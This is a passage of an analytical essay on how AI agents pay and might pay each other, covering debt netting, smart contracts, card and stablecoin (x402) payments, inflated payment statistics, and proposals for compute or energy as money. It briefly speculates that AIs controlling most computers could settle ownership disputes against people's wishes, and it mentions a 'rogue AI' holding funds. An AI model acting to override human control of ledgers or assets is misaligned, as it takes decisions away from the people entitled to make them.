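de la Rosa Esteva and Madugula (2026), in *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs*, tested netting on €19.67 billion of Romanian invoices from 2021. Cancelling loops removed 21% of the debt. Fewer than a quarter of the firms belonged to a loop, since goods mostly flow one way, from mines and farms towards shops. A method that also worked on chains did better. If A owes B and B owes C, it tells A to pay C directly. This reduced the debt by 54%, but C then has to rely on A, which it may know nothing about.

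Romania has had a state netting service for decades. It handled invoices worth 13% of GDP in 2002, but less than 1% by 2017. Putting such a service on a blockchain would make it easier to check, but, as de la Rosa Esteva and Madugula point out, it wouldn't change which debts can cancel out.

Debts that remain after netting still need a payment or another promise. *Cycles Protocol* (2025) describes a chain of debts that runs from Alice through three other people to Carol. A single transfer from Alice to Carol can clear the whole chain. If Alice has no money, a lender can give her credit, which leaves only her debt to the lender.

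Businesses can also give this credit to each other. In a mutual credit system, every member starts at zero, and a purchase lowers the buyer's balance and raises the seller's by the same amount. *Liquidity-saving through obligation-clearing and mutual credit* reports that clearing debts among members of Sardex, a mutual credit system in Sardinia, reduced their net debt by about 25%. It also reports that combining clearing with mutual credit can double the effect of clearing. Mutual credit is probably the closest real example of what Kocherlakota had in mind. It needs limits on how much each member can owe, and someone to bear the loss when a member disappears.

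Netting also needs a unit of account. If A owes B steel and B owes C software, nobody can subtract one debt from the other without pricing both in the same unit. Dollars could be that unit even if AIs hardly ever paid each other in dollars.

### What can a blockchain enforce?

Besides keeping a shared record, many blockchains can run smart contracts, which are programs that hold tokens and move them when certain conditions are met. Two AIs that want to swap tokens can use a contract that makes both transfers or neither, so neither AI has to go first.

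Smart contracts can make loans, but they can seize only what they already hold. A typical contract might require $150 of tokens as security for a $100 loan, and sell the tokens if their value falls too far. This is useful to a trader that wants to borrow without selling its tokens, but not to one that has nothing to offer as security. A contract can't make a borrower repay out of next year's earnings if the borrower keeps those earnings somewhere else.

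A smart contract also can't detect or move anything in the physical world. If an AI buys 10 tonnes of steel, a contract can hold the payment until the steel arrives, but it has to rely on a sensor or an inspector to report the delivery, and the report could be mistaken or deliberately false. If the mill keeps the steel, the contract can return the buyer's payment and perhaps take the mill's deposit, but it can't collect the steel. The same problem arises with digital work. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard for paying agents in which an evaluator decides whether the work is good enough, so both sides have to trust the evaluator.

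Even events on the ledger don't always follow the program's rules. In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO raised about $150 million in ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Its withdrawal program sent money before updating the customer's balance. In June an attacker used another program to withdraw repeatedly before the balance changed, taking about 3.6 million ether, then worth some $50 million.

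The fund's terms said that its code took precedence over any description of it in words, so on a strict reading the attacker had only done what the contract allowed. But the code also kept the attacker from moving the ether for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used that time to write software to move it to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. In July most of the network's operators adopted the new software. A minority refused and kept the original ledger going as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed.

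So the people running the computers ultimately decided who owned the ether, as a court might have. If AIs ran most of the computers, they could presumably do the same, and might settle disputes in ways people didn't like.

In *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, Chaffer (2025) proposes giving AI agents tokens that record their conduct and that they can't sell. Agents would pledge these tokens to get risky work and automatically lose some if they misbehaved, but human reviewers could overturn the penalties. People would keep that power only while agents had to use the system.

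### Working together without trade

AIs with the same goal may not need to trade at all. Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI all want to prove as many theorems as possible. If one copy has spare computing time that another can use better, it should give that time away, since both want the same result. It doesn't need a promise in return, and a copy that cheated would set back its own goal. Workers on a car assembly line also pass half-finished cars to each other without selling them, although the workers are paid wages.

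Copies of the same model won't necessarily cooperate, because they may have opposing goals, as when one negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller. But agents can cooperate for reasons other than pay, as hundreds did in the July 2026 security incident that the evaluation group METR investigated.

AIs that share a goal have no reason to cheat each other, but they still have to decide who gets what. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could do this well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. In his example, if a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world buy less of it without needing to know why.

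*Economy of Minds*, a project in which AI agents coordinate by bidding with virtual money, applies Hayek's argument to AI. A central controller that hands out every task is a bottleneck, and if it fails, everything stops. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, groups of weaker agents sometimes outperformed a more powerful AI working alone in tests that included maths, finance and chip design. This suggests prices can help agents organise themselves, but it doesn't show that prices work better than a good planner.

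Hayek's objection to central planning is weaker against AIs than it was against a ministry. A factory manager may exaggerate how much steel the factory needs, and may know things that are hard to put into a report. Copies of an AI with the same goal have no reason to exaggerate, and they can send the planner all their sensor readings. The planner still has to make sense of the data in time, and a bigger economy with more machines would produce more of it.

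It could also use prices without using money. Suppose a planner has 100 tonnes of steel. Bridges can use up to 60 tonnes, each adding 3 points towards the planner's goal, and ships can use up to 80 tonnes, each adding 2 points. The best plan gives 60 tonnes to bridges and 40 to ships. One more tonne would go to ships and add 2 points, so the planner can tell every copy that the price of steel is 2 points a tonne. A copy with a new use for steel can then work out for itself whether that use would add more than 2 points a tonne.

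Economists call this a shadow price. It works like the price of tin in Hayek's example, except that no copy pays anything or needs a balance. The points are a unit of account for the planner's own goal. What people are willing to pay affects the points only if the planner cares about people or has to buy something from them.

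## What do AI agents pay each other with today?

Outside experiments, AI agents nearly always pay in dollars or another national currency, and the money belongs to a person or a company. Often the agent doesn't make the payment itself. For example, a developer might open an account with a company that sells weather data, give the agent a key to the account, and pay the bill each month. This works if the developer knows in advance what the agent will need. An agent that finds a useful seller halfway through a job needs a way to pay on the spot, and since 2025 card networks and cryptocurrency companies have been competing to provide one.

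### Paying by card

Mastercard's Agent Pay lets an AI agent use somebody's card without seeing the card number. Suppose Priya wants her AI assistant to buy a printer for under $150. The company behind the assistant must first register it, because Mastercard lets only registered, verified agents pay. Priya then connects her card and sets limits. The assistant gets an "agentic token", a substitute card number that works only for that agent. According to Eco, a stablecoin company, the token has separate limits for each merchant and each session. The trade site Genfinity (2026) reports that it runs on the same system as Apple Pay and Google Pay.

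The assistant finds a printer for $129 and gives the shop the token. The shop's bank sends a request through Mastercard to Priya's bank, which checks the limits and approves the payment. The shop gets its money a few days later, and $129 appears on Priya's bill. The assistant never owns any money. Banks have to identify their customers, and an AI cannot be a customer because it is not a legal person, so the account belongs to a person or an organisation.

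If a thief gets hold of the token, Priya's bank normally bears the loss, as long as the token was valid and the payment kept to her limits. She can still dispute the charge, according to Eco. But if the assistant buys a printer that doesn't work with Priya's computer, nobody has committed fraud, and Visa acknowledges that it isn't obvious whether the user, the platform running the agent, the developer of the model or the merchant should be responsible. American law lets software make a binding contract for somebody who is legally responsible for what the software does, so Priya would probably have to pay and then ask the shop for a refund.

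Other schemes try to prevent such arguments by recording what the user agreed to. Mastercard says cardholders will be able to see which agent bought what. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes AP2, Google's standard for checking that a user authorised an agent's purchases. It also describes ACP, developed by OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, which lets people buy things during a conversation with an AI assistant.

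Cards are far too expensive for very small purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives Stripe's standard American rate as 2.9% plus 30 cents. The fee is $4.04 on the printer and just over 30 cents on a 5-cent piece of data, which is six times the data's price.

### Paying with a stablecoin

The most widely used system for tiny payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a message that the web's engineers reserved in the 1990s but hardly anyone used. The members of x402 now include Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*).

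Suppose an agent writing a report on shipping costs needs some port data that costs 2 cents.

1. The developer has already put $20 of USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle, in the agent's wallet. A wallet is an account on a blockchain, and whoever has its secret key can spend what is in it.
2. The agent requests the data. The seller's server replies with the 402 message, a price and an address to pay.
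3. The agent signs an authorisation for 2 cents and sends the request again.
4. A company called a facilitator, often Coinbase, checks the signature, submits the payment to the blockchain and covers the network fee.
5. The blockchain moves 2 cents of USDC to the seller, and the seller sends the data.

No person approves the purchase, and nobody had to prove their identity to create the wallet. Identity checks happen mostly when someone buys tokens with ordinary money or redeems them for it. An exchange normally has to identify the developer who buys USDC from it, and Circle has to identify the businesses that redeem tokens with it directly. For payments made between those two steps, as Hodge points out, x402 gives no way to tell who is responsible. Agents' owners can name themselves in a public registry, but most don't.

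| | Mastercard Agent Pay | x402 with USDC |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the account | A bank's customer | Whoever has the wallet's key |
| Who checks identity | The bank, and Mastercard for the agent | Exchanges and Circle, when someone buys or redeems tokens |
| Most the agent can spend | The cardholder's limits | What is in the wallet, unless its software sets a lower limit |
| Who loses if a thief pays | Usually the bank | Usually the wallet's owner |
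| Who can reverse a payment | The banks, after a dispute | Nobody, though the seller can send a refund |

The two kinds of system are starting to merge. Stripe and the payments company Tempo launched the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) in March 2026. According to the data company Dune, it lets an agent authorise a spending limit once and make many tiny payments without a separate blockchain transaction for each. Visa has contributed a version that works with cards.

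### How many of these purchases are real?

According to Grigera Naón, the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started. The count rose from about 1,500 by mid-2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

Most x402 payments were probably not ordinary purchases. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million of them on Base between September 2025 and June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They classed 21% as fictitious because a wallet had paid itself or the money had gone round a closed group of wallets. Another 64% passed between wallets that the researchers had linked, mostly because the same source had funded them. Only 15% went to somebody outside the payer's group of linked wallets.

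In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times, then all stopped within the same two seconds. In another case, a funder put $50 or $40 into each of 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single account. That account sent 98% of the money back to the funder, so making the payments cost about $7,000.

People have reasons to fake x402 payments. Public websites rank services by how many payments they receive, and stories about rising x402 traffic affect the prices of some cryptocurrency tokens. Faking payments also cost almost nothing while facilitators covered the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate those fees at roughly $356,000 for all 136.7 million payments, or about a quarter of a cent each. Payments fell sharply after the largest facilitator started charging on 1 January 2026, but some of the biggest groups of wallets also shut down that month.

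Ling and colleagues could only narrow the value of independent trade to between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes payments from outside a seller's group to services in Coinbase's public catalogue, so it leaves out private sellers. The upper figure includes all trade they could not prove was fictitious. Some linked wallets may well belong to a platform that makes payments for real customers.

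Even a real purchase may not come from an AI agent, because an ordinary program that downloads share prices every hour can also use x402. Hodge, of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million of payments on three blockchains. Removing self-payments, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Hodge then looked for wallets that made small payments of varying sizes, which accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money, or about $1.9 million. A stricter test counted only those that kept this up for months and had either registered as agents or paid more than one seller. They accounted for 0.6%, or about $150,000. Both estimates could be too low, because an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price would look like an ordinary program.

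| Count | Period | Payments | Value | What might be real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, with the data firm Artemis | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | The whole $15.0 million, since it excludes known fake and test payments |
| Ling and colleagues (Base only) | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million of independent trade |
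| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million spent by agents |

Visa says the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but its own totals give an average of about 14 cents. The typical payment may well be a fraction of a cent, with a few large ones raising the average.

Chainalysis found signs of growing use, but its figures don't distinguish real customers from fake ones. In late 2025 the median wallet made no payment until 73 days after someone first put money in it, but by the third quarter of 2026 the wait was only 18 minutes. About 90% of the active wallets that the firm examined received more money within 30 days. Someone running hundreds of wallets to inflate a ranking would also fund them and start spending at once.

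Larger totals can also mislead. Xiong and colleagues note that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer that the payer authorised by signature. The data vendor Bitquery counted $2.59 billion of such transfers in August 2026, but one blockchain, Arbitrum, accounted for 90% of the money and only 2% of the payments. Transfers that large look more like people and exchanges moving their savings than agents buying data.

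So far, agents don't seem to be paying each other much. Ling and colleagues found that money almost always went one way, from a group of buyers to a seller, and that different sellers had hardly any customers in common. If agents were forming the closed loop that worried Alexander, sellers would be spending their income with other sellers.

All these sums are tiny. The average American Walmart store takes in more in a year than all the x402 payments Hodge counted, even with the fake ones included. Agents may spend much more by card, but card payments leave no public record.

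### Why stablecoins extend the dollar's reach

USDC made up 99.6% of the x402 money that Hodge traced. When a customer gives Circle $1,000, Circle issues 1,000 USDC and puts the dollars mostly into bank deposits and short-term US government debt, so much of the money is lent to the US government. Circle promises to give the dollars back to customers who return the tokens. If the reserves earn 4% a year, Circle makes $40 a year and the person holding the tokens gets none of it. This is a private form of seigniorage, the profit made from issuing money.

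The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, turns this arrangement into law and takes effect by January 2027. Issuers must hold at least a dollar of reserves for every dollar of tokens, in cash, bank deposits, Treasury securities maturing within 93 days, or similarly safe assets. They must publish a monthly account of their reserves, and they may not pay holders interest on the tokens. They must also follow anti-money-laundering rules and be able to freeze tokens when the authorities lawfully order it.

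A stablecoin is still a promise whose value depends on who made it, much as Innes would have said. In March 2023 Circle, which issues USDC, revealed that $3.3 billion of its reserves were stuck in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC briefly traded at about 88 cents and recovered only after the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits.

A firm with a lot of dollars usually needs a bank, but an AI with no owner could hold millions of dollars in the stablecoin USDC without any bank knowing about it. Circle can still freeze a USDC wallet. In 2022, just after the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of cryptocurrency, Circle froze about $75,000 in addresses linked to it. Nobody can freeze a bitcoin wallet, so a government that wanted to stop a rogue AI would have more control over the AI's USDC than over its bitcoin, if it could identify the AI's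 wallets.

AMRO, a research office that monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, has warned that this could tie other countries more closely to the dollar. In an article for Project Syndicate (2026), it compares AI to oil, which exporters have mostly priced in dollars since the 1970s. Buyers needed dollars to pay, and exporters invested many of those dollars in the United States. AMRO thinks the same could happen with compute, the use of chips to run AI.

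AMRO argues that if American firms dominate AI and charge in dollars, companies everywhere will need dollars to operate, and that if AI agents pay one another in dollar stablecoins, the issuers will buy more US government debt. It worries that the two together would turn "technological dependence into monetary dependence". It points out that the dollar-based oil system grew out of agreements between governments, while private companies are building this one for their own reasons. It suggests that Asian countries build regional data centres and create digital tokens in their own currencies for agents to use.

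The first part seems much stronger to me. A Thai manufacturer that relies on an American AI company will need dollars whether it pays by stablecoin, card or bank transfer. It could reduce its need for dollars by running a freely available model on computers in Bangkok and paying for the electricity in baht, though it might still need them to buy the chips.

The second part is weaker because agents that spend their dollars within hours need to hold very few of them. Their payments alone would therefore lead issuers to buy little extra government debt. Stablecoins would have a larger effect if people and companies also saved in them, as many already do in countries with high inflation.

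### Which money do AI models say they would choose?

The Bitcoin Policy Institute asked 36 models what money they would use as agents if they could choose, and the models chose Bitcoin most often. But the questions made Bitcoin a rather natural answer. According to the institute's *Methodology*, the researchers told each model that it was an autonomous agent with no loyalty to any currency. The model was to judge each kind of money by a list of qualities that included speed, cost and volatility, but also "censorship resistance" and the risk that the issuer would fail to pay.

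The models chose Bitcoin most often for long-term savings, but at least three of the seven savings questions nearly ruled out dollars. In one, the savings had to depend as little as possible on any single institution. In another, the money had to be stored for a successor for 10 to 20 years without relying on any institution to survive that long. In a third, the savings could have no link to any one country's monetary policy. A model could read those questions correctly and answer "Bitcoin" without generally preferring it.

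The sample is also smaller than the 9,072 answers suggest, because 36 models each answered the same 28 questions nine times. That makes 1,008 combinations of model and question. The repeats measure how consistently a model answers the same wording, so they can't show whether it would answer a differently worded question the same way.

Wu (2026), in *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models*, tested how much the wording matters. Nine models ranked dollar cash, bank deposits, Treasury bills, gold, Bitcoin, Ethereum, an American share fund and housing. The table shows Bitcoin's results for each purpose Wu gave for the ranking.

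| What the models ranked the assets as | Bitcoin's average rank out of eight | How often it beat Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|
| A reserve asset | 6.1 | 1% |
| Reliable money | 5.0 | 10% |
| A medium of exchange | 3.6 | 90% |
| Money for an autonomous economic agent | 1.2 | 100% |

The last row supports the institute less than it seems to, because Wu's list had no stablecoins. An AI can't put cash in a wallet or open a bank account, so Bitcoin and Ethereum were the only assets on the list that it could easily hold for itself. In the institute's survey, where the models could name anything, they chose stablecoins in 53% of answers about everyday payments and Bitcoin in 36%.

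Wu also changed a model's preferences directly. Strengthening a pattern of activity inside Google's Gemma 3 that responds to Bitcoin raised the share of a portfolio that the model put into Bitcoin by 5.2 percentage points, and suppressing the pattern lowered the share by 4.6 points. A developer could presumably shift its own models' preferences in a similar way, on purpose or by accident.

In the institute's survey, *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, a few models proposed money based on energy or computing, such as kilowatt-hours or hours of chip time. They gave 86 such answers when asked how to state prices or measure value. That was 3.8% of the answers to those questions, while 47% chose Bitcoin. No model chose energy or compute for payments or savings. People had proposed energy money long before the survey, and the models were presumably trained on text about it, although the institute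 describes these answers as models inventing their own currency.

The Bitcoin Policy Institute campaigns for policies that favour Bitcoin, and its conclusions go further than its evidence. Its *Methodology* admits that models' preferences don't predict what people or companies will adopt. Yet its press release, *Study* (2026), tells policymakers to prepare for agents whose "revealed preferences" favour systems that anyone can use without permission. Economists use that phrase for the preferences people show when they spend money, but the models in the study didn't spend any.

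Agents' real payments are not much better evidence of their preferences. Agents pay in USDC because developers put it in their wallets and sellers ask for it, just as Priya's assistant pays in dollars because her card does. These payments show which money the agents' owners find convenient, not whether agents without owners would keep using dollars or switch to Bitcoin.

A better test would give agents bills to pay, wallets with several currencies and sellers who accept any of them, then record which currencies the agents spend and which they save. The results would still depend heavily on the agents' instructions. When the finance researcher Alejandro Lopez Lira had language models trade in a simulated stock market, they followed the strategies he gave them even when they lost money, and tried to make a profit only when he told them to.

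## Could compute or energy serve as money?

AI agents pay in dollars today mostly because their owners fund them in dollars. AIs that managed their own money might prefer something they could use directly, and every AI needs chips and electricity to run. Several technologists have therefore predicted that compute or energy will replace the dollar. These predictions tend to conflate three proposals, one of which is much easier to carry out than the others.

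Suppose one agent analyses some data for another and charges ten chip-hours, a chip-hour being the use of one AI chip for an hour.

| Proposal | What the seller receives | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing in compute | As many dollars as ten chip-hours cost that day | A rental price that both sides trust |
| Paying in compute | A credit for ten chip-hours, to use or pass on | Other sellers who accept the credits |
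| Backing a currency with compute | Coins that the issuer promises to exchange for ten chip-hours | An issuer with enough chips to keep the promise |

Pricing in compute changes only the unit of account, much as medieval German merchants wrote contracts in marks and paid in pfennigs. Paying in compute would make chip-hours a commodity money. A currency backed by compute could circulate like paper receipts for gold, and most holders might never redeem it. Kilowatt-hours could be used in the same three ways.

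### The argument for compute

In March 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that compute would be "the currency of the future" and that it might be the most precious commodity in the world, according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. These are different claims, because a commodity can be valuable without serving as money. Oil has been one of the world's most valuable commodities for a century, and people pay for it in dollars.

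The AI researcher Stephanie Chan developed the idea more carefully in *Compute As Money*, in July 2025. Money is powerful because its owner can turn it into almost anything. Chan argued that if AI could do nearly any job, compute would have the same power, since its owner could use it to write software, direct robots or persuade people.

But a dollar gets its owner a chair because a carpenter will accept it, while compute can get its owner a chair even if nobody else wants the compute, because an AI can design the chair and a robot can build it. Compute used this way is like an oven, which turns flour into bread without being money. Chan largely accepted this, and was more confident that compute would be a valuable commodity or form of capital than that it would replace existing currencies.

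Chan also suggested that compute could become more convertible than money. If governments or companies restricted who could rent chips, someone with chip-hours could sell the chips' output for dollars, while someone with dollars might be unable to get chip-hours at any price. That would be a good reason to own compute, but it wouldn't be a strong reason to expect people to pay with it, because sellers who aren't allowed to use chip-hours have less reason to accept them.

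*Money and collateral in an AI-first society*, a blog post by adlrocha, goes further and argues that agents will naturally pay each other in AI tokens, compute credits and units of energy, because they have no rent or food to buy. The post also argues that chips are starting to work like money, because AI startups already pledge them as security for loans. But homeowners pledge their houses for loans too, and people don't use houses as money. Yet the same post expects agents to trade with stablecoins, which are nearly always denominated in dollars.

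Chan's best historical example is Kenya, where many people without bank accounts used prepaid phone minutes as currency in the 2000s. A minute was a claim on one company's service, much like a credit with a cloud computing provider, and people accepted it because they could use it or pass it on. AIs can't open bank accounts either. But the Kenyans soon moved to M-Pesa, which let them send Kenyan shillings by phone, and AIs can already hold dollars as stablecoins. Phone minutes seem to have been a stopgap for people who had no easy way to send ordinary money.

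### How well would chip-hours work as commodity money?

Chip-hours fail the first practical test for a commodity money because nobody can store them. If a data centre leaves a chip idle on Monday, it can't rent out 48 hours of that chip on Tuesday. A saver can own the chip itself, but chips wear out and newer ones outperform them.

The lack of a stockpile also makes the price of compute volatile. When demand for gold jumps, some owners sell, and they hold so much that a year's mining adds less than 2% to the total. Nobody has a stock of last year's chip-hours to sell. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, reports that the rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 to $4.95 six weeks later. If a firm had borrowed 100,000 B200-hours, its debt would have risen from $231,000 to $495,000.

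SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that one-year rental prices for Nvidia's older H100 chip had also risen, by 40%. SemiAnalysis attributed the increase to soaring demand for Anthropic's models and for freely available ones, and to AI companies spending new funding on chips.

Compute's value wouldn't necessarily settle down if AIs came to make up most of the economy. Chan thought it might, because AIs would then both supply and use compute, so supply and demand would grow at the same rate. But people both work and shop in today's economy, and an hour's work still buys far more bread than it did in 1800. If chips became easier to make while land stayed scarce, a chip-hour would buy less and less land, whoever was buying.

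Chip-hours are not uniform either. Gold was so cheap to ship that its price could not differ much between London and Paris, but the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists rents for an H100 from $1.49 an hour at Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. The more expensive hour may come with a faster network, better reliability or a location nearer the customer, so a seller who agreed to accept an H100-hour as payment would need to know which kind it was.

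Cloud credits would work better as money than the hardware. Chan thinks an owner could divide them finely, transfer them and keep them for a fair while. But they still depend on the chips behind them, and other providers probably wouldn't accept them. Many providers also forbid customers to resell credits, which would have to change before anyone could use them as money.

### A claim to 1,000 chip-hours

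A claim to future compute avoids the storage problem, since the issuer can supply the hours when the holder asks for them. Suppose somebody received a claim to 1,000 chip-hours in October 2024 and kept it for about two years. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median rents for three groups of chips at 75 providers, which we can use to calculate the claim's value.

| Chips the claim covers | Value in October 2024 | Value in November 2026 | Change |
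|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2024 or later | $2,120 | $5,450 | +157% |
| Released from 2020 to 2023 | $1,350 | $1,600 | +19% |
| Older | $1,770 | $1,060 | −40% |

If prices in general rose by 3% a year, cash earning no interest would have lost about 6% of its value in the same two years.

The change in the top row partly reflects a different mix of chips rather than a change in prices. The group includes the B200, the B300 and the RTX 5090, which had barely reached the rental market in October 2024, if at all, so the two medians largely cover different chips. Sarı notes that each median depends on the listings available that month. The mix of listings clearly matters, since the oldest chips had a higher median than the middle group in October 2024.

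The wording of the claim matters even more. If it specifies only "1,000 chip-hours", the issuer will supply the cheapest chips it has, and the holder will get $1,060 worth. If it specifies the H100, the holder knows which chip they will get, but that chip will be outdated after a few more years. If the issuer promises whatever chip is newest, it is committing to supply hardware that nobody has designed yet, at an unknown price.

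Software improvements can also change the dollar value of a claim to chip time. Suppose an H100 could check 1,000 contracts an hour in 2024 and, with better software, 4,000 in 2026. If the price of checking a contract has fallen to a quarter of what it was, a claim to an hour of the chip's time is worth the same number of dollars as before. If cheaper checking has brought in many new customers and the price has only halved, the claim is worth twice as much. Anyone who owed 1,000 chip-hours would have to guess both how fast software would improve and how customers would respond.

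An issuer could promise a fixed amount of work instead, such as a million tokens from a model of a given quality. That would protect the holder from receiving worse chips, but the price of such tokens has fallen steeply as models have improved. Savers would lose heavily, and a borrower could repay a large debt for almost nothing.

### What can people trade in 2026?

Compute already has several published rental prices. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes hourly indices for three Nvidia chips, in dollars per chip-hour, which combine prices from cloud providers, online marketplaces and surveys of private contracts. Two AI firms could use an index like this to write a contract in chip-hours and settle it in dollars, so pricing in compute needs no new technology.

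Exchanges also want to sell compute futures, contracts that fix a price now for a later date. The exchange operator CME Group advertises its planned compute futures under the headline *The new currency for the AI economy*, but the contracts are priced and settled in dollars. According to CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026), each contract covers 730 hours, or one month, on a single H100 or B200 chip. If a trader buys a contract at $3 an hour and the index ends the month at $4, the trader receives $730 rather than any compute.

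CME Group planned to start trading compute futures on 5 October 2026. Willkie (2026), a law firm, lists rival plans from Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) with the data company Ornn, and from Architect Financial Technologies. But the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), said in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that compute might not yet be interchangeable, standardised or widely traded enough to support a normal futures market. Most buyers negotiate privately, and a few large companies may be able to move prices.

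More than 100 responses had arrived by late October, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026). Eastmoney's *美AI算力期货市场推出遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times story, reports that the CFTC extended its review in November by at least 60 days, so trading can't begin before early 2027. It also says the prediction market Kalshi has announced a similar product, but *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in August that Kalshi was already offering one.

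The main dispute is about the indices. According to Eastmoney, the head of the startup Compute Desk told the regulator that somebody would eventually manipulate an index based on short-term rentals. The Columbia finance professor Tomasz Piskorski thought the futures would be useful but worried that related companies could trade with each other to fake demand. His worry is reasonable, since many AI agent payments turned out to be transfers from a wallet to itself. Manipulation would be more serious if chip-hours were a common unit of account, because anyone who could push up the index for a day could raise every debt due that day.

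A few deals come closer to using compute as payment. The Substack newsletter defaultstate describes one of Altman's, in which a startup gives up some equity for AI tokens instead of cash, and calls compute the currency of the deal. But a startup that uses the tokens to run its own product has bartered shares for something it needs, as it might swap shares for office space. The tokens would be a medium of exchange only if the startup accepted them in order to pay somebody else.

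The same goes for the AI token allowances that some technology companies give engineers on top of their salaries. Tokens that engineers can use only at work are a tool. If engineers could sell unused tokens, the allowance would be a form of pay, but they would presumably sell them for dollars.

### What would make compute money work?

Pricing in compute already makes sense for some firms. Suppose an agent charges $30 for a service that takes ten B200-hours. At the rent Tunguz reports for early March 2026, the chips cost $23.10 and the agent makes $6.90. Six weeks later the chips cost $49.50, and the agent loses $19.50 on every sale. If it had set its price at 13 B200-hours, payable in dollars at the current rent, the price would have risen from about $30 to $64.35 and the agent would still have made a profit. The customer would then bear the risk of changing rents, which suits a customer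 that earns its income by selling compute, but not one that sells groceries.

This is probably why the few AI models that proposed chip time or kilowatt-hours in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's survey proposed them only as a unit of account.

Compute could serve as a means of payment if people could trade standard claims on it that several providers honoured. A claim might promise one hour of computing at a set level of performance in January 2028, with an independent laboratory testing whether the chips met that level. An AI could accept the claim as payment in 2026, and it could change hands several times before anyone used it. As with any circulating debt, its value would depend on whether the issuer, in this case a data centre, could deliver what it owed.

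An hour of compute in January 2028 isn't worth the same as one in June, and traders couldn't keep the two prices in line by storing compute, as they can with gold. Claims for each month would therefore be a slightly different money. A fund could solve this by holding claims for many months, replacing them as they fell due, and issuing a single coin backed by all of them. Stablecoin issuers do something similar with short-term government debt.

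The issuer of a currency backed by compute could keep enough chips idle to redeem any coin immediately, but leaving 1,000 B200s unused for a year would forgo about $43 million in rent at $4.95 per chip per hour. It would do better to rent the chips out on terms that let it interrupt customers when holders redeemed coins. This could work in normal times, but in a shortage many holders would redeem at the same time, just when the interrupted customers most needed their chips.

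There is enough compute to back a currency for AIs, but not one for everybody. The CFTC cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the AI chips installed by the end of 2025 supply between $430 billion and $1.3 trillion of computing a year. Even if every owner pledged a year's output, it would back only about 2% to 7% of the $19 trillion narrow money supply. But the $10 billion that fast-trading AIs might need to hold is about 1% to 2% of a year's compute.

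The main obstacle is therefore the coin's unstable value, not the size of the market. If one coin always bought one B200-hour, its value would have doubled in six weeks in the spring of 2026, and everyone with debts in it would have owed twice as much in dollars. The issuer could keep the coin steady by promising a dollar's worth of compute instead, but then holders would have a dollar they could spend only on the issuer's compute.

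### What does Elon Musk predict?

Elon Musk is the best-known advocate of energy as money, but he also predicts that money will disappear. In November 2025 he told the podcast People by WTF that "money disappears as a concept" (Royle, 2025, *Bad luck, six-figure earners*). He reasoned that nobody would need money "as a database for labor allocation" once anyone could have anything. In the same conversation he said that some currencies based on physics would remain, and that "Energy is the true currency" (transcript in PolitiQuote, *Elon Musk*).

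Musk has repeated both claims since. On 13 February 2026, discussing solar-powered data centres in orbit, he wrote that "the system won't use dollars as currency in the future", only "mass and energy" (Sen, *In Musk We Trust?*, 2026). In June he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that "money will stop being relevant at some point in the future" (Rogelberg, *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, 2026). Days later he posted that "Conventional money will no longer be relevant" and that mass and energy would "take the place of dollars" (Business Today, *Could AI make money irrelevant?*, 2026).

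The two claims are consistent only if "currency" means something unusual. Musk seems to mean that energy and raw materials will limit how much an economy can make. That may well be true, but something can limit production without being a means of payment. An AI that planned everything could budget its energy and steel without trading either.

If separate traders remained, they would still need an exchange rate between mass and energy. A trader offering copper for electricity has to know how much electricity a tonne of copper is worth, and how much more copper is worth than the same mass of sand. Traders would need a unit for those prices, and neither kilograms nor joules would be enough on their own.

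Musk's argument that money will become irrelevant is weaker. In Rogelberg's summary, robots will produce goods faster than the money supply grows, so prices will fall until nobody needs currency. But falling prices make each dollar worth more. If everything became 99% cheaper, a dollar would buy a hundred times as much, so people would have no reason to discard it. Royle asks who would get the larger house in the better location. Robots can build any number of houses, but the houses can't all have the same view, so people would still need some way to decide who gets which.

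### Ford, Soddy and the Technocrats

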